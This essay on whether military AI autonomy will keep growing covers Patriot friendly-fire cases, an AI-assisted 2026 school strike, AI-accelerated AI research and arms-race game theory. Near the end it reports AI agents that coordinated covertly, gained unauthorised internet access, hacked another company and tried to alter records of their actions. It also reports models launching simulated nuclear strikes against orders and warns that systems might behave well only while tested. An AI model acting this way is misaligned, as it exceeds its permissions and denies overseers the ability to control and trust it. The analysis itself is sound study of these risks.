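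People are supposed to catch these errors, but they often defer to the machine. The American Patriot air defence system gave a clear example during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile of the kind that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. A British inquiry found several causes:

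- The Tornado's identification signal was not working.
- The battery lacked its own communications equipment, which was still in transit, so its crew had a poor picture of the airspace.
- The software's criteria for an anti-radar missile were too broad, covering missiles from all over the world when only Iraq's mattered.
- The crew's training had not dealt enough with false alarms.

The next day, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the radar. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Scharre writes that the commander had only ordered the launchers readied, but they were in automatic mode and fired.

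The Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 missions in an area with some 60 Patriot units, giving the systems millions of chances to misread a friendly aircraft. With that many chances, even a tiny error rate causes deaths. The board still judged Patriot a substantial success against Iraqi missiles, but it recommended better identification of friendly aircraft and more control for operators.

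### The Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 175. A UN fact-finding mission put the number at 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and Bloomberg counted at least 123 children among the dead.

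The evidence that the missile was American is strong, although President Trump at first blamed Iran. ProPublica reported that the research group Bellingcat had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. Admiral Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. By 22 September the US military had not formally accepted responsibility.

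There is also broad agreement that the target data was wrong. The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but a fence was built between the two between 2013 and 2016, and later satellite images showed play areas and walls painted blue and pink, according to The New York Times (2026). The Defense Intelligence Agency still coded the school as a military target. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a tool that had no link to the official target database, so commanders never received the note. In a July letter to the defence secretary, Senator Kaine (2026) asked why the school had stayed on the target list for years while staff kept revalidating it as a legitimate target.

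The checks that might have caught the error had become weaker. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reported that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one. According to Erfan, no civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the strike. Sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings about severely outdated intelligence for "expediency".

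Accounts differ on what AI contributed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. Albergotti's sources said in March that the compound would have been on a list that people had compiled over decades, and that the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets. Both could be true, because software can recommend a site that people listed years earlier. Accounts of Claude's role also conflict. The Decoder says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Albergotti says it scanned and summarised documents.

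Officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI was one of several causes, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. Some Central Command staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag the outdated data, but it did not. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but people appear to have made the wrong entry.

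Two headlines went further than the evidence. Erfan's headline says the Pentagon blamed AI, but the article lists AI as one of several causes. Albergotti's headline blamed humans, not AI, within three weeks of the strike, long before investigators had finished. The best-supported account is that people entered and kept the wrong data, haste and staff cuts removed the checks, and AI made the haste possible and may have given false reassurance.

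Whether the strike was a crime is also in dispute. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, reported that the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. A criminal conviction requires a higher standard of proof. The mission rejected the idea that a missile meant for the neighbouring base had gone astray. That finding is consistent with the database error, since a missile misdirected by the error would still have hit the building on the target list.

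No evidence so far shows that an autonomous weapon hit the school. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, and Pentagon officials say that commanders make all such decisions. In the table at the start, this counts as a strike with a person in the loop. Minab is therefore strong evidence that a person's approval can fail as a safeguard, though it is weak evidence about weapons that choose their own targets. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

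### Which limits have newer models overcome?

Much of the published case against military AI concerns outdated models, so it does not show that their limits are permanent obstacles. In 2023, *PLA Daily* published complaints that ChatGPT could not take in new information in real time, could not understand errors and gave random answers on military subjects missing from its training data. By December 2026, leading models could search live sources and databases while working, find and correct many of their own mistakes, and solve problems whose answers were not in their training data. The complaint that machine learning needs large amounts of labelled data is also much weaker now, because large models learn mostly from unlabelled material.

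Other faults remain when the model improves. A better model still gives a wrong answer if a database entry is wrong and nobody has given it the correction. It could check the entry against recent satellite images or a public map, but only if somebody gives it access and enough time. Deception by the enemy also persists, because the enemy adapts to each new model.

The evidence on judgement in a crisis is harder to update. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated conflicts. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4, and all of them escalated, sometimes suddenly. Violent or nuclear actions were rare, but most models took them at least occasionally. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 more recent models, some of which launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Stronger reasoning did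 not reduce this risk. These models are now old, so the results do not describe the models of late 2026. But the finding about reasoning is a good reason to test newer models before assuming that greater intelligence has fixed the problem.

### Commanders who don't trust the machine

Commanders answer for what their weapons do, and troops may never again trust a machine that has killed soldiers on their own side. Distrust can also be a sound military judgement. Ukrainian drone makers face more pressure from jamming than almost anyone, yet every company that spoke to Livingstone for the March article keeps a person involved in the final strike, citing the risk of hitting the wrong target. The cost example also favours keeping a person involved when a wrong hit would cause a large loss.

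China's military writers have broader doubts. Of the roughly 370 articles Takagi surveyed, 132 discussed the military use of AI, and 40 of those dealt with decision-making. Writers warned that uncrewed weapons might escape control, that operations could move too fast for political leaders and cause unintended escalation, and that a machine without empathy or an understanding of the laws of war might kill indiscriminately. Some concluded that AI should assist with plans, and that humans would remain in charge of the battlefield "until the technological singularity arrives".

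These articles are evidence against the idea that armies adopt AI because they overlook its faults, but they are weaker evidence of restraint. They do not bind commanders, and the same newspaper published a three-stage path for AI in command, in which AI would first improve human decisions, then write whole operational plans, and finally dominate decision-making in battle. One writer compared the problems of present-day warfare to the horse manure in London's streets in the early twentieth century, which stopped mattering once cars replaced horses. Takagi concludes that the Chinese army is well aware of AI's dangers and is pressing ahead because it expects AI to create new forms of war.

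The "until" matters for the forecast because someone who keeps humans in command because machines are less capable has no reason to continue once the machines are better. A commander who objects that nobody can be held responsible for a machine's decision could keep objecting however capable the machine became. Most of the Chinese objections concern capability or control, although the one about empathy and the laws of war is partly moral, so better performance might not fully answer it.

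### Stopped, or only redirected?

After Minab, the American military expanded its use of AI. Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. The military also tightened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike. These repairs are sensible, and an automatic comparison with a public map might well have saved the school. They also move another task, checking the evidence, from people to software. Some defence officials still worry that outdated intelligence could cause another deadly error.

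Patriot had a similar history. The shootdowns of 2003 led to changes in identification, training and operator control, but the US Army kept the system, which is hard to give up because it stops missiles that no other system can. Ukraine has relied on it since 2023.

Commercial companies have been quicker to abandon programmes after accidents. Albergotti points out that Uber closed its self-driving programme after a single accident and General Motors ended its Cruise robotaxi service after another. But other companies kept developing driverless cars. An army at war also faces less pressure to quit than a company with customers and regulators, and it can keep an investigation secret.

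Some military programmes did stop. In 1985 the Pentagon cancelled the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun with a computer that picked out and ranked targets, because it performed poorly in tests. The army later bought the Avenger, a missile launcher that relies more on its gunner, so the job was less automated for years.

The strongest counterexample is an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile, which the US Navy fielded in the 1980s. It could fly more than 200 miles, search an area of sea and attack a ship there. The flight took about half an hour, long enough for a warship to leave and a merchant ship to take its place, and officers were reluctant to rely on it. The Navy withdrew the missile in the 1990s, partly because of this distrust and partly because the end of the Cold War had removed most of its targets. When a new long-range anti-ship missile, LRASM, entered service in 2018,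 it had far better software for telling ships apart, but crews still had to assign it a target before launch. By then the Navy had gone about 25 years without the earlier missile, although no treaty required it to.

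## Working out what changes once AI improves itself

Some of the Chinese military writers in Takagi's survey would keep people in command only until a technological singularity. The forecast's second proposition, that military autonomy will keep growing after that point, assumes that armies everywhere will do much the same. It also depends on whether self-improving AI would escape its makers' control, how quickly better AI would lead to better weapons, and whether armies would still have reasons to delegate afterwards.

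### The feedback loop

A common way to model Good's loop of machines designing better machines is a single equation:

dA/dt = cA^b

Here *A* is AI capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it grows, and *c* is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent *b* measures how strongly today's AI speeds up work on its successor. If *A* starts at 1 and *c* is 1 per year, capability grows like this:

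| Years | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 1 | *b* = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

With *b* at 0.5, the first fourfold gain takes two years, the next takes four and the one after that eight, so AI keeps improving but at a falling percentage rate. With *b* at exactly 1, every fourfold gain takes about 1.4 years, which is exponential growth. With *b* at 1.5, the first gain takes a year, the next six months, the next three months and so on, so infinitely many fit into two years. Growth in this equation never levels off for any of these values of *b* or any other, unlike in the earlier example, where the gains halved each time.

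Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the value of *b* as 1 + λ − β when AI does all the research and the stock of computers stays fixed. Here λ measures how much extra researchers add, and it is at most 1 because they get in one another's way. β measures how fast new ideas become harder to find. So *b* is above 1 only if extra AI researchers add more than the growing difficulty of research takes away.

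Ord doubts that real progress could follow the curve to infinity. An AI system has to exist before it can help build the next one, so capability rises in steps, and a finite number of finite steps never reaches infinity. The curve can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time each step takes shrinks towards zero fast enough. If every step takes at least a month, for example, progress can still be faster than exponential, but it has no mathematical singularity. The definition of a technological singularity used here doesn't require one.

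The date at which the curve goes vertical is the point by which the equation must stop describing the world, so it is a mistake to treat it as a prediction. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this type to two thousand years of world population. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts that their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and the population is still finite. Anyone who uses such a curve to date the singularity should also be able to explain what would bend it, and when.

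### How much AI speeds up AI research

By late 2026, AI was doing much of the work of building AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) collects figures published by AI companies. At Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. On these figures, the singularity had not arrived, because people were still better at some of the work. OpenAI found that its GPT-6 model failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers could finish in hours or days.

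The evaluation group METR sent staff into Anthropic to measure the effect on progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports their conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of this because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

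Anthropic's staff put the help they get from AI much higher, at about twelve times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how twelvefold help can produce only a twofold speed-up. Capability depends on computing power as well as on better methods, so methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the required increase to around ten times. Cotra stresses that these numbers are very uncertain.

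A doubling of the pace does not by itself show a runaway loop, because a single good discovery can look the same at first. In the equation, such a discovery raises *c*, while a runaway loop needs *b* above 1. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests a one-off cause. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025, which may reflect the same improvement arriving later. If a runaway loop were responsible, the pace should double again without another such invention.

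OpenAI's data shows a sharper break. In November, its chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before it is trained to reason and act as an assistant. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

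That does not mean AI is improving seven times as fast. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capability, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that general measures of capability do not show the same break in trend. AI may not have caused the break either. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and gained the benefit of two years of ordinary human research at once. Catching up would make loss fall steeply, but only for a while. Lorica reports, however, that Pachocki thinks AI could help bring a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027.

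The most direct evidence on *b* comes from comparing how fast software has improved with how fast companies have added research effort. The resulting ratio is not *b* itself, but it has the same threshold of 1, above which fully automated research would keep accelerating. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI research. If the ratio stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation.

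Limited computing power is the most likely obstacle, because new ideas have to be tested in experiments that use it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that its effect depends on how well more thinking can substitute for more experiments. If thinking is too poor a substitute, AI could start a runaway loop on fixed hardware only under conditions in which human researchers alone could have started one, which they consider implausible. The speed-up at Anthropic came without a matching jump in computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes this to rule out the strictest version of the bottleneck but not one that appears later. Davidson now considers an intelligence explosion more likely, but adds that it "still could go either way".

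There is good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but much weaker evidence that this speed-up will compound. It is therefore reasonable to treat a singularity in the next few years as a serious possibility, but not a certainty.

### A short lead and many generations

If AI self-improvement does keep accelerating, Shulman and Armstrong expect it to affect military power mainly through faster invention rather than robot weapons. A government with sole access to advanced AI for a few months could start an intelligence explosion and use the resulting AI researchers to advance every military technology at once, leaving its rivals many generations behind. One new generation of weapons rarely lets a country overcome a nuclear-armed opponent, but a jump of several generations is much more likely to, because the opponent's missiles, submarines and warning systems would all be obsolete at the same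 time.

Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its research speeds up to twelve times the old pace. Over the next six months, it makes progress that would have taken six years before. The rival, still at the old pace, makes six months' worth, which only cancels out the leader's original head start, so the gap is now six years. If the rival then has its own intelligence explosion and reaches the same pace, the gap stops growing but does not close.

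The value of a lead depends on how much AI speeds up progress. At the doubled pace that METR reported for Anthropic, a six-month lead is worth a year of progress at the earlier pace. The twelvefold gain reported by Anthropic's staff shouldn't be used in this calculation, because it measures research labour rather than the pace of progress. A clear sign of this mistake is writing that AI makes research "ten times faster" without specifying whether researchers work faster or results arrive sooner.

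Leads of six months or more have been common. Shulman and Armstrong note that the first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The United States had a monopoly for four years and did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. They argue that keeping that monopoly would have taken far more money and lives than keeping one after an intelligence explosion. But the Soviet Union shortened the American lead by spying, and stolen AI software would be easier to carry than a reactor.

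Chan and colleagues similarly argue that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and they give cyberspace as an example. They add that this prospect might prompt rivals to threaten or attack before the lead became decisive.

A government persuaded by the argument would hurry to put AI in its weapons laboratories and planning staffs. The government might then let AI decide what to build while officers still approved every strike. The five-year test set out earlier would miss this form of military autonomy because it counts only attacks that nobody approved.

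Shulman and Armstrong conclude that states have more to gain from controlling AI than they had from nuclear treaties. One more nuclear power is a limited threat to the others, since deterrence still works and existing powers protect their allies. AI capable of an intelligence explosion would threaten everyone as soon as anyone developed it, through either an accident or the developer's dominance. A country racing to be first would keep most of the benefit of winning but share the risk of an accident with the whole world, so it would accept more danger than the world would choose. In their model of such a race, the danger depends partly on the number of competitors.

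They also expect control to be harder. Governments are reluctant to restrict AI over a distant danger because of its potential for enormous gains in health and wealth. A secret AI project would be harder to detect than a secret nuclear one. Punishment might also come too late, because a state that broke the treaty and set off an intelligence explosion could become strong enough to ignore sanctions. The leading power could use its advantage to enforce safety rules on everyone, including a slower pace for the next steps, but its rivals would have little reason to wait for the winner to control them.

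All of this is reasoning from the nuclear age, not a finding about AI. It is strongest in explaining why governments would want to be first. Its weak point is the assumption that faster invention quickly becomes usable military power.

### What still takes years

Weapons have to be built and tested as well as designed. Suppose a programme takes ten years, four for design, four for building factories and producing the weapon, and two for testing. AI that designed the weapon instantly would still leave six years. With invented but plausible improvements to the other stages, the programme shortens like this:

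| | Design | Production | Testing | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 4 years | 4 years | 2 years | 10 years |
| Instant design | 0 | 4 years | 2 years | 6 years |
| Factories also work four times as fast | 0 | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| Simulation also replaces half the testing | 0 | 1 year | 1 year | 2 years |

Instant design makes the programme only 1.7 times as fast. All three improvements together make it five times as fast. A twelvefold speed-up would require finishing the whole programme in ten months. Chan and colleagues likewise warn that even superhuman AI might not accelerate technology much, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulation all take time.

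In the six-month example, the leader's new designs would be six years ahead of its rival's, but the weapons made from them would reach the troops only after years of building and testing. In the meantime, the rival could steal the designs, strengthen its nuclear forces, bargain or attack. A short lead is therefore far more dangerous if the leader can use it at once.

Automated factories could shorten the wait, but somebody has to build the first ones. If a factory could copy itself in a year, one factory would become 32 after five years and 1,024 after ten, though the increase would be small for the first two or three years. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that feedback loops outside software will take five to 20 years, while those in software might take a few months.

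Once such a loop starts, however, it may be harder to stop than the software loop. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can replicate themselves, would dramatically raise economic growth, whereas automating research alone might not. Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated Will AI Progress Accelerate* gives the software loop about a 50 percent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, compared with 65 percent for improvements in chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These percentages are one research group's judgements.

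The loops can also reinforce each other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which fully automated software research, combined with only 5 percent automation in other sectors, led to a singularity within six years. The simulation models the economy as a whole, so it would not capture delays specific to the arms industry, such as scarce explosives or a shortage of test ranges.

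Most of these delays do not apply to handing functions over to AI, since a software update may be enough. Cyberattacks also need no new factories. An army could therefore go from having humans approve every strike to having them approve none while still waiting for the first weapon its AI designed. Testing is the remaining delay, and commanders in a war can decide to skip it. Physical limits are a good reason to doubt that a singularity would fill the world with new weapons within months, but they give little reason to expect that humans will keep making the decisions.

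### What exactly would continue?

Saying that military autonomy will "continue" to grow can mean that armies will acquire more autonomous weapons, hand over more functions to machines, or let machines make more important decisions. Some of these can increase while others decrease.

Only factory capacity and raw materials limit the number of weapons. But having more weapons doesn't necessarily give machines a larger share of decisions. That share could even grow as the number of weapons falls, if an army scrapped most of its drones but let the rest choose their own targets.

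The number of functions armies can hand over does have a maximum. The supply lorry strike scored earlier would reach it after three more handovers. If the forecast is about functions, growth could end before a singularity, leaving only the question of whether armies took any functions back afterwards.

Militaries can keep handing machines higher-level decisions for much longer. Once machines choose which lorry to hit, a commander could let them choose which supply route to cut, then how to run the campaign. The next level up is strategic choices, such as whether to go to war and on what terms to stop. This sense of the forecast is the most interesting for the period after a singularity, because people would still have decisions left to hand over.

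Military writing gives only limited guidance on how far armies would go. Kania's survey covered narrow AI, not general AI that could do any intellectual work a person can. The three-stage path in *PLA Daily* goes further, but it ends with command in battle, some way short of deciding whether to fight. The writers who would keep people in charge until the singularity don't say what people should do afterwards.

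Control at this level might pass to AI without anyone ordering it. A president might have an hour to choose between three war plans, each supported by thousands of pages of AI-written analysis that no member of staff has had time to check. The president would formally make the decision, but AI would have selected the options and described what each would lead to. In the sense of human control used here, the president would already have lost much of it. A judge could check for this by asking how often leaders reject or rewrite the AI's plans, and whether anyone involved could explain why.

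Most of the reasons armies delegate to machines would still apply after a singularity. Faster machines would make slow human decisions a greater disadvantage. Jamming would remain a problem as long as there was an enemy to do it, and human workers would seem even scarcer compared with AI ones. Objections about mistakes would weaken as the machines improved, but the fear of losing command should grow as the machines became harder to understand. So the forecast is plausible for both functions and higher decisions, provided rival armies still exist and people still command them.

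### Outcomes that would break the forecast

If one power won the race and disarmed its rivals, it might build fewer weapons and could safely put people back in charge of the ones it kept. This would count against the forecast, because military autonomy would have declined without a law requiring it.

Even after winning, a government could still have a motive for delegation. Chan and colleagues warn that automating important state functions could let someone seize or hold power with the cooperation of fewer people. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their own citizens, so a government that feared refusal would have reason to prefer machines even with no foreign enemy left. Shulman and Armstrong mention permanent totalitarianism as one possible result of a national monopoly. Military autonomy could then remain near its maximum for domestic political reasons.

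AI might also advise peace or restraint. A system that estimated the outcome of a war more accurately than generals do might show both sides that fighting would gain them nothing. It might recommend a treaty, or advise its own government to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. But there is little reason to count on this, since language models tended to escalate in the simulated crises described earlier, although those models are now old. A government could also reject the advice, or suspect that an enemy had tampered with the system.

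If the government did follow the advice, whether military autonomy had continued to grow would depend on how "continue" is defined. An army that scrapped its autonomous weapons because AI told it to would have fewer weapons and perhaps fewer automated functions, but it would also have let a machine decide a question of strategy, which is close to the highest level of delegation possible. A forecaster who hadn't defined the term beforehand could count that result as either a success or a failure of the forecast.

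The forecast becomes meaningless if people no longer decide. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to get private information, and tried to tamper with records of their actions. The incident shows that a group of agents can exceed its orders, which is the failure that would matter most in an army, although this was not a military system and was a long way from a takeover.

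Stronger systems might also hide the problem until it is too late to fix. Shulman and Armstrong point out that a system could behave well during tests, while it is weak, and cause great harm after it has improved itself. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, written for Anthropic, Kaplan (2026) argues that researchers must not let AI improve itself without human oversight, because they are unsure whether it shares its makers' aims.

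If an army lost command of its machines, they would perform every military function without a person deciding, even though nobody had delegated those functions to them. Law could no longer stop them, since a treaty binds governments and these governments could not carry it out. Any legal limit meant to prevent this outcome therefore has to be working before the army loses command. Chan and colleagues similarly argue for preparing in advance, because progress during an intelligence explosion would be too fast for ordinary lawmaking.

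## Judging whether rivalry leaves states a choice, and what besides law restrains them

The forecast's third proposition, that only law would stop military autonomy from growing, could be wrong in two ways. Armies might limit autonomy for their own reasons, or rivalry might be so strong that even law could not restrain them. Vinge took the second view. He wrote that if a singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understood and feared the threat. He argued that each advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that "forbidding such things merely assures that someone else will get them first".

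He reasoned the same way about safeguards. Rules strict enough to keep a superhuman machine in check would make it less capable than machines without such rules, so competition would favour the dangerous ones. An officer could make the same argument against human control, since a drone that waits for approval loses to one that acts without it.

Vinge's argument works well against a government that forbids an advance alone, but less well when all its rivals forbid it too and they can check on each other, because then only companies or armed groups able to develop it by themselves could get there first. His conclusion about frightened governments needs the further premise that each would go ahead even if it were sure the others had stopped, which he asserts without evidence. The US Navy's withdrawal of its anti-ship Tomahawk shows that a state can resist an advance in automation. Vinge also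 left some room for choice. He compared the singularity to an avalanche that people start, and wrote that they can influence how it begins, though they may not know which push is the right one.

### Two games

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the missing premise precise. Suppose two rival states, A and B, each choose whether to hold back, which means having a person approve every strike, or to delegate that decision to machines. Each cell in the tables below gives A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

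The first table is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B delegates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A delegates** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by delegating whether B holds back (5 against 4) or delegates (2 against 0). B faces the same choice, so both delegate, as in the world Vinge describes. Each gets 2, though each would have got 4 if both had held back.

Lowering only the payoff for delegating alone, from 5 to 3, produces a stag hunt. The name comes from a story of hunters who can catch a stag if they all cooperate, or a hare each if they don't.

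| | B holds back | B delegates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A delegates** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now A does best by matching B, whether B holds back or delegates, so its choice depends on how much it trusts B to hold back. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* to A, and delegating is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. Two states that both prefer restraint will therefore delegate if each is only 60 percent sure the other will hold back.

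In a prisoner's dilemma, something has to change the payoffs for states to hold back, such as a treaty with penalties. In a stag hunt, reassurance is enough, and states can reassure each other without a treaty. So the claim that only law would stop them is much more plausible if they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

Even there, restraint can last if the same states face the same choice year after year. A gains 1 point for a year by delegating first. If B then does the same, A loses 2 points in every later year compared with mutual restraint. A state that cares about its future would hold back, provided that its rival would notice the change and could still respond. A singularity could remove the rival's ability to respond. If the winner could disarm the loser, as Shulman and Armstrong fear, it would avoid the later losses that would otherwise deter it from moving first.

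### Which game describes autonomous weapons

The most important factor is how much a state gains by delegating to machines while its rival holds back, and that gain varies by function. Russian jamming would give Ukraine a reason to use self-guiding drones even if Russia gave up its own, and warships would still need automatic guns against fast missiles. Militaries delegate these functions regardless of what the other side does. They may not regard it as a loss when both sides delegate, in which case there is no dilemma for a treaty to solve.

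The case is less clear for choosing targets. An army that delegates this choice when its rival does not gains speed and needs fewer staff, but it also suffers from the machine's errors. If those errors do enough harm, they lower the army's payoff from 5 to 3. Better AI makes fewer errors, which raises the payoff again. A singularity that made machines reliable could therefore turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

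Automatic nuclear launch is at the other extreme. A state with missile submarines hidden at sea can retaliate hours or days after an attack. Letting a machine decide to launch would gain it almost nothing and could start a nuclear war by mistake, so it has good reason to hold back even if its rival doesn't.

Holding back is also less risky for a state that can catch up quickly. An army that already has autonomous drones may be able to let them choose targets with a software update, so a rival could break an understanding overnight. But a state that had held back could follow within days if it kept the same software ready. Suppose this raises its payoff from holding back alone from 0 to 1. In the stag hunt, the probability it must assign to its rival holding back then falls from two-thirds to one-half. The drawback is that both armies keep tested autonomous software ready to use.

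Trust is hard to build because a drone whose operator approves each strike looks just like one whose software decides. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses are so similar and entangled that inspectors would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for instance through distinct hardware or watermarks.

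An argument that rivalry leaves states no choice must consider what a government would do if it were certain that its rival was holding back. The answer distinguishes a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt. In both, each side would arm if the other did, yet writers often call any arms race a prisoner's dilemma on that evidence.

### When safety slows a team down

In the two games, states can choose only yes or no, but states racing to build advanced AI also choose how careful to be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled that choice as a contest in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and a maximum µ equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team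 with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A higher µ means skill counts for more in the race and cutting corners for less. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone.

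Take two teams with *e* at 1 and µ at 2, and suppose at first that neither knows its own capability or the other's. Each has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point, and a win is worth at most 1, so it gains at most half a point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and the extra point of disaster risk in those cases means it loses half a point on average. Cutting safety therefore never leaves a team better off, so both teams choose complete safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

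If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, a weak team has a reason to gamble. In equilibrium each sets *s* at *c*/2, so a team with the maximum capability of 2 takes every precaution and a team with a capability of 1 runs a 50 percent risk. The more capable team always wins. The higher of two random capabilities between 0 and 2 averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is one in three.

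If both teams' capabilities are public, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, because if it were any more careful, the other team could overtake it by cutting precautions and still have some chance of success. A lead of 1 or more allows complete safety, but the lead is smaller than that in three races out of four. Averaged over all races, the risk of disaster is 42 percent.

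The formulas give these risks for other cases, all with µ at 2:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information raises the danger because it lets a team see when cutting corners would benefit it. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak. When capabilities are public, two strong teams also cut corners if their capabilities are close. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, making capabilities public can be safer than each team knowing only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot.

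Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects, none of which requires a treaty. No team in their model can stay out of the race, so the model doesn't prove that states must enter one. It also leaves out spying, sabotage and the chance to change course once a rival gets close.

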